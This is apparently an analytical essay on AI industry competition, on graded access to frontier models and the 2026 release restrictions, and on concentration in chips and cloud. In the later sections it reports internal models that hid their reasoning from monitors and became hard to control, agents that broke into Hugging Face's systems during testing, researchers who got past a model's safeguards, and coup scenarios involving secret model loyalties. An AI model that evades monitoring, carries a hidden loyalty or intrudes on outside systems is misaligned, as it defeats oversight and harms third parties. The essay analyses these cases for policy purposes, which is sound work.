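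In their explanation, the effect of competition depends on how close the firms are. Suppose a leader earns 100 and a firm that is behind earns nothing. If competition is mild, two equally advanced firms earn 40 each, so either can gain 60 by pulling ahead. If competition is fierce, they earn only 10 each, so either can gain 90. Fiercer competition therefore gives level firms more reason to pull ahead. But a firm that is behind gains 40 by catching up when competition is mild, and only 10 when it is fierce. Applied to AI, this suggests that fierce competition makes frontier companies try harder but gives fast followers less reason to catch up.

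The wider evidence is mixed. In the 1990s, Griffith, Van Reenen and Richard Blundell found that British industries that became more competitive later produced more innovations. Within each industry, however, firms with larger market shares innovated more.

Aghion himself wants governments to act. According to Caixin's *Tech Monopolies Could Blunt AI’s Economic Gains, Warns Nobel Laureate Aghion* (2026), he thinks AI could add more than one percentage point a year to productivity growth over the next decade, but warns that market concentration could reduce the gains. INSEAD Knowledge's *Will Our Institutions Keep Up With AI?* describes his concern that AI will repeat the history of information technology, when a few large firms came to dominate, fewer new firms appeared and productivity growth slowed. A French commission he co-chaired recommends encouraging open-source models and securing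 access to training data, but warns that too much regulation would hurt start-ups more than large companies.

Aghion's position is compatible with part of Goldstein and Salib's argument, because he is especially worried about cloud computing and chips, which they leave aside. The economist Brian Albrecht also thinks the number of firms is a poor guide to competition. In *Contestability matters more than concentration*, he says the lesson from Aghion and Howitt is to ask whether a market is contestable, meaning that new firms can enter and leaders can lose their place.

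### Large revenues, thin margins

Goldstein and Salib imagine a future in which AI companies are enormous but not very profitable. World output grows by 10% a year, from about $110 trillion now to $672 trillion in 2045. Four AI companies have automated about 6% of the economy, and each has revenue of $10 trillion a year, roughly 15 times that of Walmart or Amazon today. But competition keeps their profit margins around 1%, similar to those of American grocery stores, so each earns a profit of $100 billion a year. Society gets cheap AI, investors get poor returns, and wealth inequality may fall. Goldstein and Salib consider this plausible but do not predict it.

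The scenario is hard to reconcile with their argument about innovation. If prices barely exceed the cost of running the models, the 1% margin has to pay for training new ones. That margin would be enough if training costs stayed near today's level, but not if they grew as fast as revenue.

An OECD paper, *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), finds that AI patenting is associated with faster growth in markups, the gap between prices and costs. This is only a correlation, and it covers many kinds of AI besides general-purpose models.

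*Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy Revised* (Nordhaus, 2005) concludes that consumers received most of the benefit from technological advances in the United States between 1948 and 2001, while producers captured only a tiny fraction. A 2004 version of the paper puts the producers' share at about 2.2% for businesses outside farming. Innovators initially kept around 7% of the benefit, and their share shrank by roughly a fifth each year. The "alchemist fallacy" is the belief that someone who discovers how to make gold will stay rich, even though the discovery will make gold cheap. Nordhaus blames this fallacy for the 1990s bubble in technology shares.

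If AI follows this pattern, its users will gain far more than its developers, and investors may be paying too much for AI companies. But an average over half a century is weak evidence about any one industry. The data also end in 2001, and INSEAD Knowledge reports that average markups in the United States have risen since 2000 as the most profitable firms gained market share. Even 2.2% would be $220 billion a year if AI produced annual benefits worth $10 trillion. The estimate also doesn't measure how consumers divide the other 98%, or how much workers lose if AI replaces them.

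### Who else could profit, and who governs

In the scenario for 2045, the four companies spend 99% of their revenue, or $39.6 trillion a year, on energy, computing and other costs. If their suppliers had market power and made a 10% profit on those sales, they would earn about $4 trillion a year, ten times as much as the four AI companies combined.

Goldstein and Salib chose to study only the market for models, and they accept that chips and cloud computing look more concentrated. Besides TSMC, they mention ASML, which dominates the supply of machines that print advanced chips. They do not predict whether this concentration will last, but point out that Google has challenged Nvidia by designing its own AI chips. Showing that the model market is competitive therefore answers only part of the argument by Narechania and Sitaraman, who also worry about the industry's other layers.

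Advocates of public AI point out that low prices give people no say in how companies run their models. Customers can at least switch to another model, but job applicants can't choose the one an employer uses to screen them. Goldstein and Salib think AI companies could be "immensely powerful" even without market power, and they favour more public control over the companies' decisions, especially those that put society at risk.

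These economists would rather share the gains from AI through regulation and taxation than make the companies distribute profits to their users, since the companies currently put all their profits back into research. In the scenario for 2045, though, a 30% tax on the four companies' profits would raise only $120 billion, less than 0.02% of world output. If competition kept profits that low, a government that wanted to share the gains would have to tax something else.

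## The case for restricting the most capable models, and what the limits of 2026 showed

Many people who work on AI safety want developers to release the most capable models to vetted users first, or only to vetted users indefinitely. This puts them at odds with developers who promise AI for everyone and economists who trust competition, who both assume that a good model should spread widely. "Access" in the safety argument mostly means using a model, whereas published weights also let people modify one, and plans for a single government-backed project concern who decides how to run it.

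### When one user can harm many

Most tools that criminals misuse harm a few people at a time. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon, or break into the computers that control a power grid, could let one person harm millions.

Suppose 100 million people use a model and each gains $100 a year from it, or $10 billion in total. Ten of them want to cause a disaster, and the model gives each a 1% chance of doing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is also $10 billion, so misuse by one user in ten million is enough to cancel out the benefit to everyone else.

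Nobody knows the real numbers, so the example shows only why a tiny minority of users can matter. The 1% must also be a chance that the attackers would not have without the new model. If an older model or a textbook would help them just as much, withholding the new one would not reduce the risk.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, close accounts, add safeguards or switch the model off. Once the weights are public, users can remove the safeguards, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out. Because nobody can undo the release, uncertainty about the danger is a good reason to wait, although people who would have studied the model or adapted it to their own needs lose out.

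The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) gives a different reason for caution, largely to do with races between developers. For example, a developer with a six-month lead that needed four months to make a powerful new system safe could stop to do the work and still be ahead. If it had published its methods and code, its lead might be only one month, and the same pause would let a rival that might take less care overtake it. Bostrom still expected the short-term effects of openness to be mostly good, favoured openness about safety methods and developers' goals, and thought openness could make it harder for a small group to monopolise AI.

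### A head start for defenders

Graded access is an option between publishing a model and withholding it. The developer gives some people more of the model's abilities than others, or gives them those abilities sooner. The usual aim is to favour defenders, such as the people who maintain important software.

A head start helps defenders because they can use a new model to find and fix software flaws before attackers have an equally good one. Suppose the developer releases the model to everyone after H months, and somebody else publishes an equally capable one after L months. If the developer's release has no effective safeguards, the head start lasts for the shorter of H and L. If the safeguards hold, it lasts for L. Good safeguards can therefore extend the head start well beyond the day of release, but no restriction by a single developer can extend it beyond L.

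Biological threats are harder to defend against than cyberattacks because the human body can't be patched like software, and developing, testing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer than a few months. The reasoning that supports a temporary restriction on cyber abilities therefore supports a lasting one on some biological abilities.

OpenAI's argument that wide access helps defenders as well as attackers is partly compatible with graded access, but the two differ over who counts as a defender. A large bank has a security team that can join a vetted programme. A small-town hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used piece of software may need the model as much, but is less likely to be admitted.

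### One project instead of several

Some proposals would go further and concentrate the development of advanced AI in a single project. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The commission wanted the US to build AGI before China, but a single project also appeals to people who worry about safety, because it would have no domestic competitors to race against and a government could guard it like a weapons laboratory.

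*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, finds both advantages doubtful. A single project would probably reduce racing among Western companies, but regulation could achieve some of that too, and competition also gives companies reasons to scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research. Pooling Western chips might lengthen America's lead over China, which would leave more time to pause at a dangerous moment. But China might pool its own chips in response, and a project that politicians had justified as a race would be hard to pause.

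The effect on security is uncertain for a similar reason. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them. It would also be a more valuable target, so foreign governments would try harder and sooner to steal its weights. Forethought thinks theft would become more difficult but can't tell whether the added difficulty would outweigh the attackers' extra effort.

An international project would share control among countries. Researchers at Forethought have examined versions led by the United Nations or a coalition, including one based on Intelsat, the intergovernmental consortium that began running communications satellites in the 1960s. The Intelsat version would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure that members invest in and use. It depends heavily on membership and voting rules that the United States would accept. Such a project could give people in many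 countries some say over AI through their governments, but countries outside the coalition would have none.

### Concentration as a danger in itself

Forethought's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that a single Western project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. With no competitor, the project would have little commercial reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would fall further behind. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice wrongdoing. The project and the US government would also depend on each other more than the government and several separate companies would.

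Good design could limit some of this. The government could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, or forbid the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But a project with enough power could ignore or reverse these policies. Rival companies have a more dependable motive to sell to the public, because they would go out of business otherwise.

The extreme case is a seizure of power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, describes three ways AI could help a small group take over a country. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials, who might refuse an illegal order, with AI systems that obey only them. Someone at an AI developer could give its models a secret loyalty that would go undetected as the models spread through government and the army. Or a few people could have sole use of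 AI with unmatched abilities in areas such as planning, weapons design and hacking. Restricting access to protect the public makes this third route more likely.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* extends the worry to the whole world. If AI progress became fast enough, the first project to build AGI might be able to stop everyone else from building it. The project could then choose whether to give power back, for example by publishing its weights. The article calls this scenario speculative. It depends on AI research accelerating very quickly, and the evidence for that is so far mixed.

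Concentrated control could also fail through ordinary mistakes. Konwinski, who accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, argues that "safety is error correction". Medicine and aviation became safer because many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. When scientists need a company's permission to work with the most advanced models, fewer independent people can check the company's claims. The research commons described earlier would give independent scientists state-of-the-art models to examine.

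The comparison with aviation is limited because the industry survives a crash and investigators can learn from it, while an engineered pandemic might kill millions before anyone could learn from it. Konwinski's argument therefore supports examining a dangerous model more strongly than releasing it. Konwinski rejects "openness at all costs", and the research commons does not require release. Its researchers could study a model under supervision, though somebody would still have to decide who may join the commons.

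The risk of misuse grows with the number of people who have access to a model, and the risk of a seizure of power grows as that number gets very small. Giving access to an intermediate number of users can limit both risks. In the earlier example, one user in ten million was an attacker, so a thousand users chosen at random would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including one, and vetting would lower it further. If those users were organisations, the risk of misuse would be higher, because any of their many employees might misuse or leak the access. But a thousand independent organisations in many countries would be far harder for one group to dominate than a single laboratory. Access for thousands of vetted organisations therefore sacrifices little protection against misuse and provides much more protection against abuse of power than exclusive control by one developer or government.

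### Who restricted what in 2026

Until 2026 this debate was mostly hypothetical. That year, companies and the US government restricted several models under very different arrangements.

| What they restricted | When | Who kept access | Who decided | On what basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | From early April | About 50 organisations, with about 150 more to follow | Anthropic | Its own judgement |
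| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 to 30 June | No customers at first, then about 100 US organisations for Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department | An unpublished order under export-control law |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June to 9 July | A small group of partners | OpenAI, at the White House's request | A voluntary arrangement |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | Disclosed in August | Anthropic's staff | Anthropic | Its own judgement |
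| The strongest cyber abilities of OpenAI's Astra | Announced in September | Trusted testers | OpenAI | Its own safety threshold |

### April: Mythos Preview for chosen defenders

In early April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, but limited access to members of a programme called Project Glasswing. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) described the decision to withhold it from the public as unusual. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, along with $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

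The partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws by early June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and Anthropic said that checking, reporting and repairing the flaws had become the bottleneck. A longer head start helps defenders less if they already know of more flaws than they can fix.

On 2 June Anthropic said it was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It chose partners whose failure would do great damage, and for most of them it estimated that a major attack could affect over 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration a scarce defence. But Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, and two hundred organisations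 are at most about one in a thousand of those.

Anthropic chose the partners itself, and those it left out had no independent body to appeal to. Some may also have lost business to rivals that Anthropic had chosen, which is the commercial harm described earlier.

Because Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, restricting it for its skill at finding security flaws also made scientists and small firms wait for better help with ordinary work. Anthropic ended most of this wait on 9 June by releasing Fable 5, which limits what the model will do rather than who can use it. The release was consistent with Anthropic's statement a week earlier that, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards robust enough to release Mythos-level cyber abilities to everyone, because Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block those abilities. They also blocked some harmless work, since Anthropic had deliberately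 made them strict enough to stop requests that were probably innocent.

### June: an order that shut out everyone

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites an official who confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality at such short notice, so it switched off both models worldwide.

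The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got past some of Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it repeated the researchers' tests on other models, and that several weaker ones, including one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws. If this is right, the shutdown denied attackers almost nothing, because they could have used a model that was still on sale.

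Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The government could have corrected it by publishing its own evidence, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that the government had published neither the order nor the reasons for it. The government also had not explained why it singled out one company. Some observers suspected a political motive, because the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February.

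The legal basis was also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the Commerce Department relied on its power to control emerging technologies and to block exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. For the first time, the department treated the model itself as a controlled technology and treated letting a foreigner use it over the internet as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had taken the opposite view of software used remotely. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department may not already have had that power. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

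The department began easing its controls on 26 June, when it let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that there were around 100 of them. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to customers the next day. Anthropic was then still negotiating over access to Mythos 5 for more partners, including those abroad. Foreign defenders therefore waited longest, even though attackers operate across borders and an attack on a foreign supplier can reach American customers.

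In response to the government's intervention, Anthropic trained a new safeguard that stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It also promised officials earlier access to its most advanced models, quick warnings about serious weaknesses in its safeguards, and computing power for government research. Those promises could matter more than the 18-day shutdown, and a government with a published procedure might have obtained them without shutting out every customer.

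Anthropic said governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set by law, with clear rules and technical evidence. It also proposed a common scale for how serious a safeguard failure is, based on how much the failure adds to what people can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could learn of it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion. The scale would give officials a reason they could defend in public. But the companies drafting it, which include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, would also be subject to it or sell the models it covers, so an independent body would need to check their scores.

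### GPT-5.6: a request instead of an order

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that, in the same month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' source said the offices made the request because GPT-5.6 had abilities like those of Mythos. OpenAI's own tests had put the model below the company's "critical" threshold for cyber abilities.

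An executive order of 2 June had directed agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which companies could show the government a powerful model up to 30 days before a wider release, according to Fortune (2026). The scheme was not ready, so officials approved customers case by case. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reported that their criteria were unclear.

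OpenAI complied but disliked the arrangement. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. It called the limited preview a short-term step towards a wider release. OpenAI was already working with officials before the order against Anthropic, so fear of a similar order was not its only reason to agree. But the government had just taken a competitor's product off the market, so its request was hard to treat as optional.

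The White House cleared the model after technical tests and talks with OpenAI. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) dates the general release to 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The delay gave officials time for testing, and the reported plan was for intelligence agencies to spot threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the model. The government has not published its findings, so outsiders cannot judge whether the delay prevented anything.

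It caused less disruption than the order against Anthropic, since nobody had yet built their work around GPT-5.6. Businesses usually find it much easier to do without a model they have never had than to lose one overnight. Checks before release are therefore better than recalls, provided companies know in advance what the checks are.

The two June episodes divided President Trump's allies in the technology industry. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quotes David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, warning that restrictions could cause America to lose the race with China. Other investors and executives objected more to the lack of rules than to rules themselves. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but complained of "a moving target". The start-up founder Siméon Campos pointed out that even with clear tests,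 a company can learn to pass a published test without making its model safer.

### The time gained, and how soon open models catch up

The value of all these delays depends on how long it takes for someone to publish the weights of an equally capable model. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that leading open-weight models were four to five months behind closed ones on some cyber tests. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber abilities at six to seven months.

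The export order lasted 18 days and the GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13, which is between 6% and 15% of that lag. A pause this short can help if officials use it to test safeguards or warn defenders, but it hardly changes how long defenders have before an unrestricted model arrives. Mythos Preview gave Glasswing's partners a longer head start, about two months before Fable's release. If Fable's safeguards hold, that head start will last the full four to seven months, until some time between August and November 2026. Most of the time that Anthropic's graded access could give defenders therefore depended on the safeguards on the public version, so the government had good reason to care whether they worked, even if its evidence against them was weak.

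The lag may have been longer for Mythos than for earlier models. The institute warned that its July result did not show whether open-weight models would soon match the jump in ability that came with Mythos Preview. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined a new model from Moonshot AI, which planned to publish its weights by the end of the month. In a simulated attack on a company network, TechInformed reports, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for the best open-weight model of June. This contradicts a late-June Axios report, based on two evaluations, that Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American ones on cybersecurity.

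Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. So the restriction gave defenders about half a year, perhaps a little more. The UK institute similarly concluded from its own figures that defenders have "a short window to prepare" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). Whether that is enough depends on how fast they can install fixes, and many organisations run old software for years.

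A restriction by American companies or officials also doesn't apply to foreign developers. If they publish strong models, people who can't use the American ones will use those instead. Chinese open-weight models were already gaining users in June, although Axios attributed this to their low cost. Restrictions could add to the shift by sending some users to models whose makers can neither monitor misuse nor withdraw the product. A longer head start would need cooperation from China, or at least from its leading developers.

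### August to November: models that stay inside

From August the question changed from when to release a model to whether to release it at all. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, its next flagship, because it could not rule out critical cyber abilities. By September it had concluded that Astra had reached the critical threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). It decided to give most people most of the model, as with Fable, but to limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first.

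Anthropic disclosed in August that its staff were heavily using an unreleased "Model 2" for programming and generating data, and that it had no plans to release the model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it routinely trains exploratory models it never means to sell, so this was not necessarily a safety restriction. Either way, Anthropic could use a better model for its own research than its customers could buy.

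In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside and around the companies. The models had become hard to control in tests, and some showed signs of hiding their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Some staff thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted to stop training new models.

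The sources were anonymous, and the article gives no figure for how many employees share their view. But neither company denied their account in its published reply. A spokesperson for OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold models back even if doing so hurt its own interests, and added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

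Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the model-sharing company Hugging Face during internal testing earlier in the year. Mills attributes the incident to unreleased models. Vetting customers could not have prevented it, because no customer was involved. Restricting access protects the public from people who would misuse a model, but not from a model that its developer can't control. That danger calls for stronger containment, outside inspection or a halt to training.

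Mills reports that one solution under discussion is to keep the most advanced models inside the companies and sell products built with them for business, science and mathematics. As with the drug-discovery system mentioned earlier, people could then benefit without using the models themselves. This solution would also give a few companies exclusive use of the world's most capable AI, which is one of the conditions that *AI-Enabled Coups* warns about. A series of individually defensible decisions not to release a dangerous model would concentrate power without anyone having chosen that outcome.

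Outside inspection could reduce both dangers, but the arrangements of June 2026 mainly covered releases. The executive order's 30 days of early access and the tests that Anthropic promised the government both come before a wider release, so neither applies to a model that a company never plans to release.

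## Is the market concentrating? Prices, entry and control of computing power

The arguments about monopoly and competition lead to different predictions about prices, entry and ownership, which can now be compared with several years of data. The evidence differs by layer of the industry. Many more companies sell models than in 2023, and at much lower prices, but a few companies own a growing share of the chips. "Access" here means both a customer's use of a model at a given price and a developer's use of the computing power that models need.

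### Many new developers, few new leaders

In its June 2026 brief, the OECD counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. The number of models available rose from 22 to 453. Most of these models are much weaker than the best, so the OECD also counts the developers on what it calls the AI Economic Frontier, the set of best models at each price. Suppose model A scores 70 on a test and costs $10, B scores 60 and costs $1, and C scores 55 and costs $2. A and B are on the frontier, but C is not, because B is better and cheaper.

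The number of developers that reach this frontier rose from 2 to 8 in three years. They include large technology companies and AI specialists from both the United States and China, and they usually stay on the frontier for only a few months. But a developer only has to offer the best value at some price to be on the frontier, which is why B is on it in the example despite being much worse than A. Fewer than eight developers may be able to build a model as capable as the leader's.

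*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines sales to businesses through Microsoft's cloud and through OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models. By December 2025, 85 AI developers had offered models on OpenRouter, of which 75 specialised in open models and 10 in closed ones. The number of closed developers had not changed since April, so almost all entry has come from companies that publish their weights. This fits Goldstein and Salib's account of fast-following, but it is weak evidence that a newcomer can join the leaders.

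Customers on OpenRouter move quickly to new models. The ten most popular models of December 2025 accounted for about 60% of use, and none of them had existed in February. Customers could also choose among several strong suppliers, though these were mostly the same few companies all year. Anthropic's share peaked at 50% early in the year, Google's passed 40% by the summer, and Elon Musk's xAI then took a large share from both.

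OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate that it accounts for just under 1% of all inference sold. Its customers are disproportionately young technology firms, and its figures leave out people who use chatbots such as ChatGPT directly. It is also designed to make switching between models easy, whereas a bank or hospital that has built its systems around one model would probably switch much more slowly.

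### Why one price fell by 80% and another by 99.9%

Companies charge software developers by the token, a piece of text that is often slightly shorter than a word. Published estimates of how far the price has fallen differ enormously:

| Estimate | Fall in price | Period | What it follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Nearly 80%, or about 5-fold | January 2024 to April 2026 | Prices across the market, adjusted for quality |
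| Mozilla | 98%, or 50-fold | Three years to 2026 | Models about as good as GPT-4 |
| Demirer and colleagues | 99.9%, or 1,000-fold | About two years from 2023 | The cheapest model about as good as GPT-4 |

The main reason for the gap is that Demirer and colleagues track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed level of ability. Suppose the only good model in 2023 scores 50 and costs $20. Two years later, a small model also scores 50 and costs 2 cents, while a new flagship scores 100 and costs $10. The lowest price for a score of 50 has fallen by a factor of 1,000, but the flagship's price per point is only 75% lower than the 2023 model's, at 10 cents instead of 40. An index for the whole market has to cover both new models, and the more weight it gives to flagships, the smaller the fall.

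The periods also differ. The OECD's comparison starts only in January 2024, so it misses part of the sharp drop in token prices between mid-2023 and early 2024. Mozilla's figure, a drop from $20 to 40 cents per million tokens (Carey, *Mozilla Report*), is also for models at GPT-4's level of ability. But models with the same test score can differ in price by a factor of up to 100, so the result depends heavily on which model is chosen to represent that level.

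Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis repeat the thousandfold estimate in the 2026 journal version of the study. The estimate fits someone content with the abilities of 2023, which now cost almost nothing, but not someone who always wants the best model. The average price customers paid on OpenRouter barely moved in 2025, staying near $1 per million tokens for the text they sent and between $2 and $4 for the text they got back. Customers used the savings to upgrade, and the ability of the typical model in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on an index where the best model scored just over 0.7.

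Most tasks do not need the best model. Translators on OpenRouter used models that scored 0.32 on average, and programmers used models that scored 0.51. Competition can therefore keep ordinary uses cheap even if only a few companies can supply the most demanding ones.

Falling prices are weaker evidence of competition than they seem, because the cost of running a model of a given quality has fallen too. Even a monopolist usually passes on part of a cost saving, since a lower price brings in more customers. To tell whether competition is also pushing prices down, economists would need to know whether prices have fallen as fast as costs, but developers do not publish the cost of running each model.

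### Cheaper tokens, more expensive tasks

A lower price per token does not always mean a lower bill. The OECD warns that AI agents can use orders of magnitude more tokens on a task than a chatbot. An agent works in steps, and at each step the model reads its instructions again, along with files, search results and a record of what it has done so far.

Suppose a chatbot uses 2,000 tokens to answer a question, at $10 per million, so the answer costs 2 cents. The price then falls by 80%, to $2 per million, but the customer switches to an agent that takes 50 steps and reads 4,000 tokens at each. The agent uses 200,000 tokens, so the task costs 40 cents, 20 times as much. Discounts for text that the model has read before would reduce the difference but not remove it.

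Forty cents may still be a bargain for work that would take a person an hour. But a firm without a substantial budget cannot give agents thousands of such tasks a day, even if the price per token is low. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the supply of computing power to produce them. If that continues, the price per token could stop falling or even rise, whether or not developers compete.

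### Open-weight models win tokens but little revenue

An open-weight model costs roughly 90% less than a closed model with the same test scores, because hosts compete to sell access to it. By late 2025 more than 20 companies were selling inference on some of the most popular open models, whereas most closed models have a single seller. Developers of closed models also rarely cut a model's price after launch, and often introduce its successor at the same price.

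Despite the discount, open models' share of tokens is below 30% in the 2025 version of the study. In its monthly data, the share rose from about 25% in January to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December as customers took up a cheap closed coding model from xAI. Demirer and colleagues suggest two reasons why most customers pay more for closed models. The test scores may miss important differences in ability, or customers may distrust open models because of weaker brands, worries about privacy or a lack of support.

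There is evidence that open models lag behind closed ones in both quality and support. On a demanding test of agents reported by Carey, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 83% of the tasks and the best open model 68%. The open model therefore failed almost twice as often, which matters a great deal to a company that has to fix the results of each failure. In a survey of developers for Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, 79% used open models but only 51% had put one into a working product, compared with 63% for closed models. The firm that ran the survey blamed missing infrastructure as well as quality.

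Newer figures for open models' share vary even more than those for prices. Tunguz (2026) found in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* that open models accounted for 69% of the OpenRouter tokens he could trace to a named model in one week around the start of June 2026. In July, Mozilla put their share at about a third of real-world use and 4% of revenue. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* draws on the same Mozilla report and also gives 4% of revenue, but it puts their share of tokens at 20%.

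The lower share fits the revenue better. Nagle and Yue found that closed models cost six times as much as open ones on average. If customers buy 20 open tokens at $1 each and 80 closed tokens at $6 each, they spend $500, and only $20 of that, or 4%, goes to open models. For a third of tokens to bring in only 4% of revenue, closed models would have to cost twelve times as much. The higher shares could still be right for 2026, because cheap models suit agents that use huge numbers of tokens, but then the revenue share is probably out of date.

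Open models matter far more to users than to investors. They limit what closed developers can charge for ordinary work, and users can modify them. But they bring in little money to pay for the next model, which helps explain why Meta and others have turned towards closed weights.

The ceiling is useful only if open models stay close behind. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026, which is about as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. The lag is longer for some abilities. On a test that involves understanding photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months, similar to the gap in cyber abilities described earlier.

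With open models four months behind closed ones, a leading company has little time to charge high prices. But Epoch AI measures this lag mainly against closed models that are on sale. Since the summer of 2026, leading companies have kept some stronger models for internal use, so the models the public can download are more than four months behind those the companies can use, though how much more is unknown.

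### Who controls the computing power

Markets further up the supply chain are much more concentrated, although the most quoted figures are old. The OECD cites shares from 2023, when three companies had 74% of the cloud market and Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most often used for AI.

Newer figures suggest that the cloud market as a whole is not becoming more concentrated. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26% of it, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, a total of 61% (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). The OECD's 74% uses a different definition of the market, so the gap between the two figures does not show a steep fall. Synergy Research Group, which supplied the 2026 data, put the three companies' combined share at 61% in the same quarter of 2023, 62% in 2024 and 63% in 2025 (*Cloud Market Share Trends*, 2025).

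The three companies have kept their combined share while the market more than doubled, from $68 billion a quarter in 2023 to $168 billion. They still take customers from one another, and in the past year Amazon's share fell by three percentage points while Google's rose by three. Among the newcomers, SpaceX, which bought xAI, has 3% of the market, and Anthropic and the chip-rental company CoreWeave have 2% each. Synergy's chief analyst expects many newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge.

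These figures cover every kind of cloud service, including ordinary data storage. Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Nvidia's 90% share probably overstates its control of AI computing, because the figure covers only GPUs. Epoch AI shows that Google, which owns more AI computing power than any other company, relies mostly on chips it designed itself. Amazon also designs AI chips, and Anthropic has planned to buy many of Google's. Developers can therefore use other suppliers, but those suppliers may also be their competitors.

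The companies that own the chips often do not build the leading models. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates of chip use from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) with its information on suppliers from *AI Chip Owners*. Figures are in millions of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Developer | Computing power used, December 2025 | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
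| Google DeepMind | 1.6 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.2 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta | 1.0 | Meta |
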